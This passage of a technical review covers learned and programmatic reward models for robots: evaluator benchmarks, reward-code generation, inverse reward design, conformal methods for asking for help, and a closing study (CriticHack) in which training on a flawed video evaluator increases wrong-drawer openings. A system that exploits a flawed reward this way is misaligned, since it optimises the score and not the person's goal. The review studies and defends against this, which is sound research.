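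On a measure that weights rises and falls equally, a program that always answers "rising" did better than half of the specialised single-camera evaluators. Larger versions of the same model scored about the same as smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to fix the problem.

Some falls are less clearly lost progress than others. About half (863 of 1,702) mark the end of a failed attempt. The labelling program gives temporary credit while the robot tries to grasp something and removes it if the grasp fails. If an evaluator never gave that credit, its score has no reason to fall, but the benchmark still counts the unchanged score as a miss. This makes the overall figures look somewhat worse than they should.

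The 66 falls where the robot undid something it had achieved are a fairer test, and evaluators responded to them more often. Robometer detected 55%, and one version of Robo-Dopamine, which compares the state before and after a movement, detected 68%. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, even though it had the best combined score for falls among specialised evaluators with one camera. In a video where the robot swept a book and its shelf off the table, the scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted dropped to nearly zero, while VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before the accident.

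Part of the reason may be that many evaluators learn from successful runs, where progress increases with time. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 runs that had setbacks or ended incomplete. Robometer's score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with task progress in 75% of them, as one might expect from its t/T labels, while GPT-6.1 Sol's did so in 39%. The two correlations were usually close, though, so even Robometer does more than measure time. Training on reversed videos may also help it less than intended, because a real setback, such as dropping a book, doesn't look like a video played backwards.

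### Wrong places that look right

An evaluator can recognize a drop as a setback without knowing the instruction, but it has to check the instruction to see that a neat placement in the wrong basket isn't progress. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5 kept rising until it reached full completion. Of the nine evaluators plotted, only VLAC-Cut ended with a score near zero.

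The benchmark contains 54 falls of this kind. General-purpose models detected between 4% and 35% of them when they compared neighbouring frames, and at most 6% when they scored the whole video. None did much better than chance, given how often it reported falls in general. Robometer detected roughly a third, well above its chance rate, and no specialised evaluator detected more than half. Robometer's training on videos of the wrong task could partly explain its lead over the general-purpose models, but swapping the whole task is a much cruder change than swapping one basket for another.

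With only 54 cases, the exact percentages could change a good deal on other videos, but the weakness is probably real because it appears in all seven general-purpose models. It is also the mistake that matters most for the art bag, because a robot can grasp, carry and release the clay perfectly and still pack it into the wrong bag.

Almost every evaluator gets worse when the camera doesn't show the decisive moment. In one successful run, the robot put a bottle opener into a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from a wrist camera that showed only the front of the drawer. None of the tested evaluators had a way to answer "can't tell". Extra cameras help some models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, compare neighbouring moments.

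### Turning a remark into code

A reward written as a program avoids some of these difficulties because it can use measured positions and speeds instead of judging a picture. It can also express how the robot should move. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, turns everyday remarks into such programs. When someone watches a robot push a ball and says "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the new code subtracts half a point whenever a measured speed is above 0.02.

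ROSETTA works in three steps. First, GPT-4o works out what the remark refers to, using images of the last run and the person's earlier remarks. For example, one person asked for the robot to start further back, then later said "no, get it to the center". The system has to infer that "it" is the ball, that "center" is the middle of the target, and that the earlier request still applies. Next, GPT-4o plans the task as a series of stages. Then another language model, o1-mini, writes the code and checks it against a list of common mistakes in reward design.

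The robot trains a new policy in simulation for each of up to three versions of the code, and the person picks the result they like best. The person doesn't have to train a reward, but the robot still has to learn a policy after every remark.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 remarks in five simulated scenes. People were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of their remarks, and the average success rate was 87%. Eureka and Text2Reward, which also write reward code, did about as well as ROSETTA when the remark only corrected the current task, but ROSETTA did much better when the person changed what they wanted.

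The success rate measures whether the robot did what the code rewards, which isn't always what the person asked for. Sometimes ROSETTA returned nearly the same program after an oddly phrased remark, and the robot then succeeded at the old task. In another case, a person asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. They chose a policy that pushed the ball feebly in the right direction, with a success rate of zero, over policies that reliably picked it up and placed it. The code's target was an exact point beside the bin, but the person cared more about the push. Only 66% of the policies that people chose had the highest success rate among the options.

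On a real robot arm, ROSETTA's policies for arranging coloured cubes succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first remark and 80.0% after the second. However, these tests covered only four pairs of remarks.

### Searching for a program that works

A language model's first attempt at a reward program often fails. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has the model revise its programs based on how they perform in simulation. To make this practical, it uses a humanoid robot controller that can follow a new reward without further training.

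The controller takes a list of numbers z that selects a behaviour. InterEvolve finds z by applying the new reward to about 50,000 stored states from the controller's training. Each state s has its own list of numbers, B(s), and z is a weighted average of these lists, rescaled to a fixed length. The weight of a state with reward r is proportional to

r · exp(β · r)

With β = 10, a state with reward 1 counts about 297 times as much as one with reward 0.5. With β = 0, it would count only twice as much, and the few relevant states would have little effect on the average. Xu and colleagues varied β for one fixed kicking program. The robot succeeded in 0% of runs with β = 0, 59% with β = 10 and 28% with β = 30. At β = 30, the average usually depended on only about three states.

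A reward program consists of stages, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. In the program for putting a box on a table, the reward in the first stage is

1.46 · h · c + 0.44 · v − 0.21 · w

Here h rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as the box passes a height of 0.85 metres, v is the speed of the box towards the table, and w is its overall speed. The contact term c is exp(−5d), where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the box. When the box is 0.90 metres up, the first term is worth 1.07 points if the hand is touching the box and 0.09 if the hand is half a metre away. Without c, the program would also favour stored states in which the box is flying through the air. Once the box is within about 0.2 metres of its target, the second stage rewards the robot for letting go and keeping still.

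In each round, the language model receives the task, the best program so far, and a report of which success criteria failed, and generates several new programs. A numerical search tunes the constants in each program, such as the 1.46 above, over 192 simulated runs. The best new program replaces the old one only if it also does better from other starting positions, by more than chance would explain.

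On eight kinds of task with a large box, including carrying, tipping and kicking it, the final programs succeeded 86.5% of the time on average. The model's first programs succeeded 32.2% of the time, or 34.6% with tuned constants, and programs written by people reached 18.0% with tuned constants. So structural changes account for most of the gain, although InterEvolve also had more attempts and used 2.1 GPU hours per kind of task, compared with 0.6 for tuning alone. Tuning still mattered, since the full method reached only 51.6% without it.

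### The same program with another box

Xu and colleagues then ran the finished programs unchanged on a plastic box, a small box and a suitcase. The controller had trained with all three, but the search for programs had used only the large box. Where the table shows two success rates joined by an arrow, the first is for the unchanged program and the second is for the program after a person adapted it. A single figure means adapting the program didn't help.

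| Task | Large box | Plastic box | Small box | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a mark | 100% | 0% → 98% | 0% → 98% | 0% → 92% |
| Carry at chest height | 100% | 19% → 98% | 30% → 95% | 98% |
| Tip onto a new face | 95% | 78% → 94% | 28% → 89% | 31% → 97% |
| Kick to a mark | 59% | 33% | 66% | 8% → 19% |
| Lift onto a support | 92% | 81% → 89% | 70% → 94% | 92% |
| Average of all eight | 86.5% | 37.5% → 78.5% | 35.9% → 88.7% | 59.0% → 84.6% |

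The adapted programs did nearly as well on the new objects as on the large box, so the controller could handle the new objects, and most of the failures came from the rewards. The clearest example is the pushing program, which succeeded every time on the large box but never on the others. Shifting its height limits to suit the new boxes raised success to at most 25%. A program with many tuned constants can overfit to one object as much as a badly learned reward does.

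A person made the adaptations, so the final figures show that better programs exist but not that the automatic search would find them. It plausibly would, but each new object would need another search in simulation, which could take hours and would require an accurate model of the scene. GIFT needs a few calls to a language model. The two methods also solve different problems. GIFT determines which objects the person cares about, while InterEvolve starts from a request that already names the object and works out how to reward moving it.

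### What the instruction leaves out

A reward supplied by a foundation model saves a new user a lot of work. If they type "Pack my bag for art class", a current vision-language model would probably give a high score to a run that ends with clay in the bag, even with no demonstrations.

But the instruction leaves out most of what the person would have shown. Suppose two runs end with the clay in the bag, but in one of them the arm swings a wet brush over an open laptop. An evaluator that only checks whether the robot carried out the instruction has no basis for scoring the other run higher. InterEvolve has the same problem, because it derives its success criteria from the request before the search and never changes them. Demo2Reward uses demonstrations, but only to learn what the end of the task looks like.

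RRM-Bench-1K can't measure this loss because its labels cover only what the instruction requires. Some evidence of it comes from a real-robot study cited by Liang and colleagues, in which Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found that learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that people rejected.

A longer instruction could still leave out a preference, because people often notice what they want only when the robot does something else. One remark in the ROSETTA study was "go slower, that's stressful to watch". Someone with that preference would move the arm slowly when guiding it by hand. If speed is on the robot's list of features, inverse reinforcement learning can infer the preference without anyone mentioning it, and GIFT would then apply it to the clay.

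It may be better to combine the two kinds of reward. The survey includes CoRe, a method that adds a term learned from a vision-language model's preferences to a reward written as code. For the art bag, an evaluator could score whether the clay belongs in the bag, while the old weights determine how the robot carries it there. Someone would still have to put the two on a common scale, because a score from 0 to 1 doesn't specify how long a detour around the laptop is worth taking.

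## When should a robot ask or hold back instead of generalising?

GIFT and the foundation-model evaluators score any new scene, even when little evidence supports the score. The robot could instead avoid whatever its training didn't cover, or ask the person what to do. But avoiding harmless objects wastes effort and asking questions takes up the person's time, so the robot needs a way to tell when either is worthwhile.

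### A reward as evidence about what the designer wanted

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that drives over dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the engineer never thought about. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the engineer picked a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Any other reward that agrees with that behaviour is then about as likely to be the true one. In symbols,

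P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β · θ · φ̃) / Z̃(θ)

θ̃ is the list of weights the engineer wrote, and θ is a candidate for the true weights, with probability P(θ) beforehand. φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that a robot following θ̃ collects in training. A larger β means a more careful engineer. Z̃(θ) adds up the same exponential for every reward the engineer could have written.

Computing Z̃ exactly requires planning a route for every possible reward. One approximation uses the Z from maximum entropy IRL instead, which makes the method equivalent to running IRL on β imaginary demonstrations by a robot that follows θ̃. The same reasoning therefore applies to a reward learned from real demonstrations.

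Suppose the training map has a dirt route of four cells and a grass route of two. The engineer writes −1 for each dirt cell, −3 for each grass cell and nothing for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route (−4 against −6). Let β be 1, and suppose the engineer's only alternative was a reward that leads to the grass route. If the true weights for dirt and grass match the written ones, the engineer would choose the written reward 88% of the time. If the true weight for grass is −1, the same as for dirt, the engineer would choose it only 12% of the time. The true weight for lava doesn't affect either percentage, because neither route crosses lava.

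On the new map, a short route crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses five dirt cells. The table starts from four equally likely candidates.

| Candidate for the true reward | Dirt, grass, lava | Probability | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is bad | −1, −3, −10 | 32% | −12 | −5 |
| Lava doesn't matter | −1, −3, 0 | 32% | −2 | −5 |
| Lava is good | −1, −3, +10 | 32% | 8 | −5 |
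| Grass is no worse than dirt | −1, −1, 0 | 4% | −2 | −5 |

A robot that follows the written reward drives through the lava. Averaging over the candidates gives the same result, because good lava and bad lava cancel out and the short route still scores −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, which picks the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ* = the trajectory ξ for which the minimum of θ · φ(ξ) over the candidates θ is highest

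The worst case is −12 for crossing the lava and −5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the robot scores three points less than it would have by crossing.

### Worst cases need a point of comparison

Risk-averse planning is sensitive to how an engineer defines the features. Suppose the robot records "avoids lava" instead of "crosses lava", with the same possible weights of −10, 0 and +10. The candidate rewards still give the same set of preferences between the two routes. But the short route now scores −2 under all of them, while the detour could score as low as −15, so a risk-averse robot takes the short route through the lava.

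Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this by measuring every trajectory against a reference. They tried the starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how good the other available trajectories are. The training average worked best. No training route crossed lava, so relative to that average, the reward of the short route across lava is uncertain again.

In the simulated maps, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a detector for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like the target. A household robot that must give every object a name from a fixed list might have the same problem. The experiments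 used simulated designers, so they don't show whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

The same caution would make the robot worse at packing the art bag. "Pack the paintbrush" and "pack art supplies" fit the demonstrations equally well, so the clay's worst case is 0, the same as the dish scrubber's. If there is even a small penalty for lifting an object, the robot leaves the clay on the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that having the robot ask the designer questions would fix it, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea.

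### A separate reward for each environment

An engineer can also narrow down the candidates by writing more than one reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the engineer tune a reward for one environment at a time, without worrying about whether it works in the others. The robot then combines them by multiplying the evidence:

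P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃_N) ∝ P(θ) · P(θ̃₁ | θ, environment 1) · … · P(θ̃_N | θ, environment N)

Each factor has the same form as before. A reward for a room without a vase provides no evidence about vases, so a carelessly chosen number for vases in that reward does no harm.

In one study, 30 people tuned rewards for five grid worlds. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a vase, a table, and a person's head and torso. Everyone tried both the separate method and the usual one of finding a single reward that works everywhere. Across the two studies, the separate method took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

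In further tests, the separate method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When each contained only two, or all five, the two methods did about equally well. The separate method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. In all of these studies, people saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, whereas a real engineer would have to work it out.

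Ratner and colleagues' method makes rewards easier to write, but it doesn't make the robot cautious, because the robot maximises the average reward over the candidate reward functions. If none of the training environments contains lava, the robot may still drive through lava in a new one.

### A lit candle next to the clay

The next two scenes are hypothetical, with invented numbers. They use the earlier reward R = 2φ₁ − φ₂, where φ₁ is how close the paintbrush is to the bag and φ₂ is the gripper's height. GIFT maps the clay to the paintbrush. A lit candle stands between the clay and the bag, and the demonstrations contained no candles.

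Carrying the clay straight past the flame scores 3.8, as in the earlier example. Going around the candle takes the clay slightly out of its way and a little higher, and scores 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Keeping still scores 2.1. GIFT labels the candle "distractor" because it isn't an art supply. The old reward has no term for distractors, so the robot takes the direct route, which brings the gripper and whatever it holds close to the flame.

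A cautious planner adds a feature that is 1 if the arm passes within 20 centimetres of the unfamiliar object. Weights of −2, 0 and +2 on this feature fit the demonstrations equally well.

| Run | GIFT's score | Worst case for the cautious planner |
|---|---|---|
| Past the new object | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Around it | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Keep still | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The cautious robot goes around the candle, although it has no information about fire.

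In the second scene, an orange takes the candle's place. Nothing in the table changes, so the cautious robot makes the same detour and needlessly loses 0.3 points. If a box blocks the detour, the robot compares 1.8 with 2.1 and leaves the clay where it is to avoid the orange. On an ordinary kitchen table with a dozen unfamiliar objects, it might hardly move.

This comparison favoured the cautious planner because it followed GIFT in counting clay as a paintbrush. A strictly cautious planner would be cautious with the clay too.

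People can tell the two scenes apart because they know that candles burn and oranges don't. GIFT's language model also encodes that knowledge, but GIFT prompts it only about whether an object fits the intent.

### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

A robot that can't tell which option is right can ask, but one that asks about everything is not much use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. This statistical method turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

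KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next steps, and adds a fifth option for "not listed here". It then asks the model which option is correct and reads off the probability of each letter. To find out how far to trust these numbers, a person labels the correct option in N example scenes. Each scene gets the score

κ = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct option)

For an error rate ε, KnowNo sorts the scores and sets q̂ to the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks the person to choose if there are several.

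With 19 labelled scenes and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 17th smallest score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. When the model assigns 0.48 to packing the clay, 0.36 to packing the crackers and less than 0.10 to each other option, the robot asks "clay or crackers?" If the clay gets 0.80, the robot packs it without asking.

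The right option is in the set at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor, but poorer probabilities make the sets larger and the robot asks questions more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled scenes, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also used a slightly stricter threshold so that they could reuse one set of labels for many new scenes.

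A real robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated tastes. It completed 74% of the tasks, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the runs. In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of the tasks, compared with 81% under a simpler rule that adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total.

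### Where the guarantee stops

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and that assumption fails when a robot encounters something new. If none of the 400 scenes had an open flame, the 85% doesn't apply to scenes with candles. The 85% is also an average, so a robot could achieve it while getting every candle scene wrong, if those scenes were rare.

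The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, as *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out, and on the arm being able to carry out the chosen step. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the second assumption. Their system, UPS, samples ten motions from the robot's policy and predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the scene. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and estimates how likely each is to be what the person asked for, with "none of the above" as another option. Conformal prediction then selects which options to keep. If several outcomes remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct the motion, and later learns from the correction.

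UPS also handles intent differently from GIFT. It has the model list several possible intents with probabilities, judge each outcome under each intent, and add up the results:

P(outcome is right) = Σ P(outcome is right | intent) · P(intent | instruction)

For example, someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions use the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model assigns high probability to the right-hand hole being correct. When it has to list the intents, it includes the possibility that the person is left-handed and shifts some probability to "none of the above".

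On a real robot arm, UPS raised success with ambiguous instructions by 15% (apparently percentage points, which would be three of the 20 trials for each task) over the same system without calibration or questions. It also took less of people's time in a cup-sorting task, where they had to step in for 6% of the time steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 10% when they watched and intervened as they saw fit.

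### Weighing a question against a mistake

Conformal prediction treats all errors alike, but packing crackers instead of clay is a nuisance and setting fire to a sleeve is an emergency. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the decision from what each mistake costs. A language model judges whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can carry it out, ask or refuse. The costs are the operator's choice, and Derner mostly uses these:

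| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. The expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for carrying it out and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so the robot should carry it out rather than ask only when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only risk is that the instruction is ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6. When the robot will have to make a second decision after hearing the answer, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the expected penalty of that decision is lower than the expected penalty of acting or refusing now.

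Derner fitted the probabilities on 432 household instructions, then tested the system unchanged on other household instructions, a factory cell, a delivery robot and a smart home. The tests used three small language models, each with and without reasoning, and covered only decisions about text, with no moving robot. On household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a plain prompt that had the model choose an action directly. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but it carried out only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It also needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one.

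Derner notes that a conformal guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes. But a conformal rule fitted on the same household data had about the same cost in the factory and delivery tests (0.053 against 0.052) and a slightly lower cost in the smart home (0.105 against 0.120). The rule can evidently still work without the guarantee, but nobody can say in advance how well it will work.

### Reward models that withhold a score

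The score from a learned reward can also reflect uncertainty. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that compares short clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration. The best match indicates how far the robot has got. The robot earns one point if the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, and nothing otherwise. *RARM* sets the threshold for a strong match by comparing the demonstration with itself, so it needs no examples of failure.

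Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt to fold a piece of clothing. With RARM, the failure earned half as much reward as the success. Without the threshold, the failure earned 1.89 times as much as the success, and four other reward models gave it between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much. This is only one pair of runs, but RARM also gave better results in training on a real robot. After 90 practice runs, the robot folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 attempts with RARM, compared with 9 with Robometer's reward and 7 with a reward given only for complete success.

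Withholding reward discourages the robot from exploiting strange situations, but it doesn't make the robot avoid them. When the robot is near a candle, RARM might give no reward for a few moments, but the robot could still earn the rest by finishing the task.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026; a different group from InterEvolve's) uses negative scores instead. The researchers edit images from successful runs. Some edits turn the run into a failure, for example by making the gripper hold the wrong object or close on nothing. Others change only harmless details, such as the background or the colour of an irrelevant object. Halfway through a task, the original and the harmless version both have a progress value of 0.5, while the failure has −0.5.

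In simulated tasks, training on the edited images raised the robot's average success from 72.2% to 80.6%, and to 86.8% when the model also saw the history of the run. On two real arms that had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row, history helped far more than the edits did. Successful insertions rose from 46 to 50 out of 80 with the edits alone, to 67 with history alone, and to 71 with both.

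A negative score is a prediction that the run is failing, not a measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues state that the score is not a calibrated probability of failure, and that a comparison score of zero means equal progress rather than uncertainty. The edits they treat as harmless also include adding irrelevant objects to the scene, which could train the model to ignore a lit candle for the same reason that GIFT does.

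### What GIFT would need in order to ask

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT does not calibrate its confidence or abstain when it is unsure. They propose a similarity measure that accounts for uncertainty but have not built one.

GIFT already prompts its language model for three possible motivations. If it also gave them probabilities, as UPS does, the robot could detect when they imply different actions for an object. Suppose "pack art supplies" has a probability of 0.6 and "pack painting supplies" 0.4. The clay belongs in the bag only under the first motivation. If either mistake carries a penalty of 3 and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, packing the clay has an expected penalty of 1.2 and leaving it 1.8, so the robot should ask. Once the first motivation is more than two-thirds likely, the robot should pack the clay without asking.

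The probabilities would have to be trustworthy, and GIFT's current vote over ten mappings probably can't provide that. Derner's system also takes ten answers from a language model, and on the household instructions used for fitting, all ten agreed 74% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. A vote that is so often unanimous does little to show which answers are doubtful. In two of the six model set-ups, a system relying on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. Adding the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky each instruction was fixed this. GIFT could collect similar ratings for each object, but someone would have to check them against labelled objects from homes like the one where the robot works.

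GIFT would also have to separate irrelevant objects from dangerous ones. A further prompt could have the model predict what might go wrong if the arm came close to each distractor. If the model estimated a 5% chance that passing close to the candle would cause damage worth 100 points, the expected loss would be 5 points, and the robot could take the 0.3-point detour without asking. For the orange, the expected damage would be close to zero, so the robot could go straight past.

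The person's answer about the clay would also tell the robot whether to pack a sketchbook. It wouldn't help with the candle, which is a distractor under both intents. To keep the arm away from the flame, the reward would need a term for hazards, and someone would have to decide how many packing points to give up for a given distance from the flame.

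## Where is adaptation by inferred intent expected to fail?

Asking questions and avoiding hazards protect a robot only if it can tell that something is wrong. In adaptation by inferred intent, an error can go unnoticed at several steps because each step uses the previous one's output without checking it. A language model infers the intent, a recognition system names the objects, the mapping matches them with familiar ones, the reward scores the result, and a planner or policy acts on the score.

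### Several intents fit one demonstration

GIFT's prompt illustrates the problem with an imaginary task involving a banana and a scalpel, for which the sample answer lists three possible motivations. The person may want to keep food away from sharp tools, keep items of the same category together for transport, or keep sharp tools away from things that someone may pick up. All three involve the same two features, so more demonstrations with the same objects would do little to show which motivation the person has.

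The person's two possible concerns call for different behavior on a table with a craft knife and a television remote. If the person is worried about food, the remote is a distractor and the knife can touch it, but if they are worried about hands, the robot should keep the two apart.

Amin and colleagues admit that the language model can choose the wrong level of generality, but they do not report how often it does. Their test used objects that people can group in more than one way, but it counted only wrong matches between objects.

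The harm from inferring too broad or too narrow an intent depends on the task. When the robot is packing, too broad an intent puts clutter in the bag. When it is carrying coffee, too broad an intent causes a detour, while too narrow an intent can lead to a ruined phone. So it might make sense to prefer broader intents when the robot should keep things apart than when it should bring them together. GIFT prompts for the most specific category in both cases.

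Better demonstrations can help distinguish between possible intents. Packing a metal paintbrush fits both "metal items" and "art supplies". If the person also packs a wooden pencil, or a reference trajectory shows the robot packing a screwdriver, "metal items" no longer fits. But someone has to anticipate the confusion, or else the robot has to ask a question or the person has to correct it later.

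### Preferences that common sense gets wrong

In GIFT's drawer task, a paper ring counts as worthless, and storing it with the valuables is an error. But a parent whose daughter made the ring might want it kept with the valuables. The language model cannot infer that preference from the name "paper ring", and a demonstration with a diamond ring would strengthen the usual reading of "valuables".

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX's common-sense reasoning handles widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. The experiments did not measure how badly it does on those, because the people in them had preferences almost anyone would share, such as protecting electronics from coffee, tissues from a candle and glass from a bowling ball.

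A correction would only partly solve the problem. If the parent types "Keep the paper ring too", FLEX can add the ring to its list of features, but it can generalize that feature only by using properties in the scene description, such as "paper" or "round". The description probably doesn't include "made by my daughter", so the robot might start saving paper napkins.

Uncertainty estimates may not catch the mistake either. Ten runs of the same language model could all reject the paper ring, because most people would. A system that asks for help only when the model's uncertainty is high would then not ask, unless someone had calibrated it on this person's choices.

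The FLEX paper suggests personalised user models as a remedy but does not implement one. Questions about a single feature have already captured some unusual preferences, such as one participant's exception for spatulas near a hot stove. Such methods take more of the person's time, which is hard to avoid when general knowledge is misleading.

### Wrong names and missing properties

GIFT's results assume correct names for every object, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real descriptions may cause failures they haven't explored.

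Small error rates add up in a cluttered scene. TidyBot's recognition system reached 95.5% accuracy in its best condition. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would label all the objects on a 12-object table correctly only 58% of the time.

A correct name can also leave out the property that matters. Suppose the person demonstrated with dry paintbrushes, but the new one is covered in wet paint. Because both are paintbrushes, the robot treats them as a match and puts the wet one in the bag beside a sketchbook. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a robot can compute distance from the positions of objects but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. A reward without that evidence can't account for the wet paint.

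Giving the language model images as well as names might reveal the wet paint. FLEX's developers propose a similar change, and they expect that text alone won't be enough for soft objects and fast movements. Detecting some properties, such as the temperature of a closed pot, would require another sensor. Nobody has measured how much any of these changes would improve GIFT.

### What the mapping leaves out

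Even with the right intent and complete descriptions, GIFT's mapping records only which training object each new object corresponds to. The robot would therefore keep a brimming bowl of soup no further from a tablet than it kept a half-full cup from a laptop.

The mapping can also miss dangerous combinations of objects. Suppose a person demonstrates packing a cleaning caddy with a sponge and washing-up liquid, and the new cupboard contains bleach and an acidic descaler. Both are cleaning supplies, so both go in the caddy, but they release chlorine gas if they leak and mix. The language model receives all the names at once and could recognise the problem, but it can't express it in the required dictionary, which only pairs each new object with one old object or with "distractor".

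A linear reward with one feature per product can't express the problem either. If each product in the caddy is worth 2 points, the bleach and the descaler together are always worth 4. To make the pair worth −50, someone has to add a feature that is 1 only when both are inside, with a weight of −54.

Adaptation may also fail when an object plays a role that no training object played. Suppose the person carried an open cup around a laptop, and the new cup has a watertight lid. The lid matches nothing in training, so GIFT labels it a distractor. The robot then still carries the cup around the laptop, although the lid makes the detour unnecessary.

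These failures follow from the form of the mapping, but no experiment has measured them. GIFT's third prompt includes an instruction to explain how the state or the features would have to change to suit the old reward, but the system message limits the output to the dictionary. A possible remedy is to let the language model output the explanation, then use a second call to check it for missing roles and dangerous pairs. FLEX can already add a missing feature, but only after a person has pointed out the problem.

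### Training can amplify a reward's mistakes

When a robot uses a reward only to choose among a few prepared movements, a movement that the reward scores too highly can do harm only if it is one of them. Training a policy on the reward makes such overrated behaviour more common.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CriticHack*. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They compared policies trained on scores from Robometer, the video evaluator, with policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

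| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on repaired Robometer scores | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the success rate rose by ten percentage points, but openings of the wrong drawer rose by almost eleven. Another evaluator, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong openings.

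Robometer's overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the policy had failed by opening the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Overall accuracy stayed high because most failures were fumbles that achieved little, which were easy to tell apart from successes.

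Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula closely related to the one in maximum entropy IRL. Their training method favours high scores but also penalises the policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a run is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(r / β)

where r is the run's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Before training, Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to openings of the wrong drawer and 0.32 to all runs together. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18.

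As a rough illustration, suppose every run had the average score of its group and β were 0.5. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30%, and openings of the wrong drawer from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Openings of the wrong drawer can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the other failures.

The researchers also predicted where training would do harm in another task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy picked a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead. They predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements, where the decoy was nearly the same red and stood in a position that Robometer favoured. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

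### Checking and repairing the score

This explanation also gives developers a test to run before training. They record about a hundred to a few hundred runs of the starting policy, label the ones with the wrong object, and check whether those runs score higher on average than the runs they could replace. The test was right in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made seven of the predictions in advance. It covers only mistakes that someone has thought to label, and the studies involved just two tasks.

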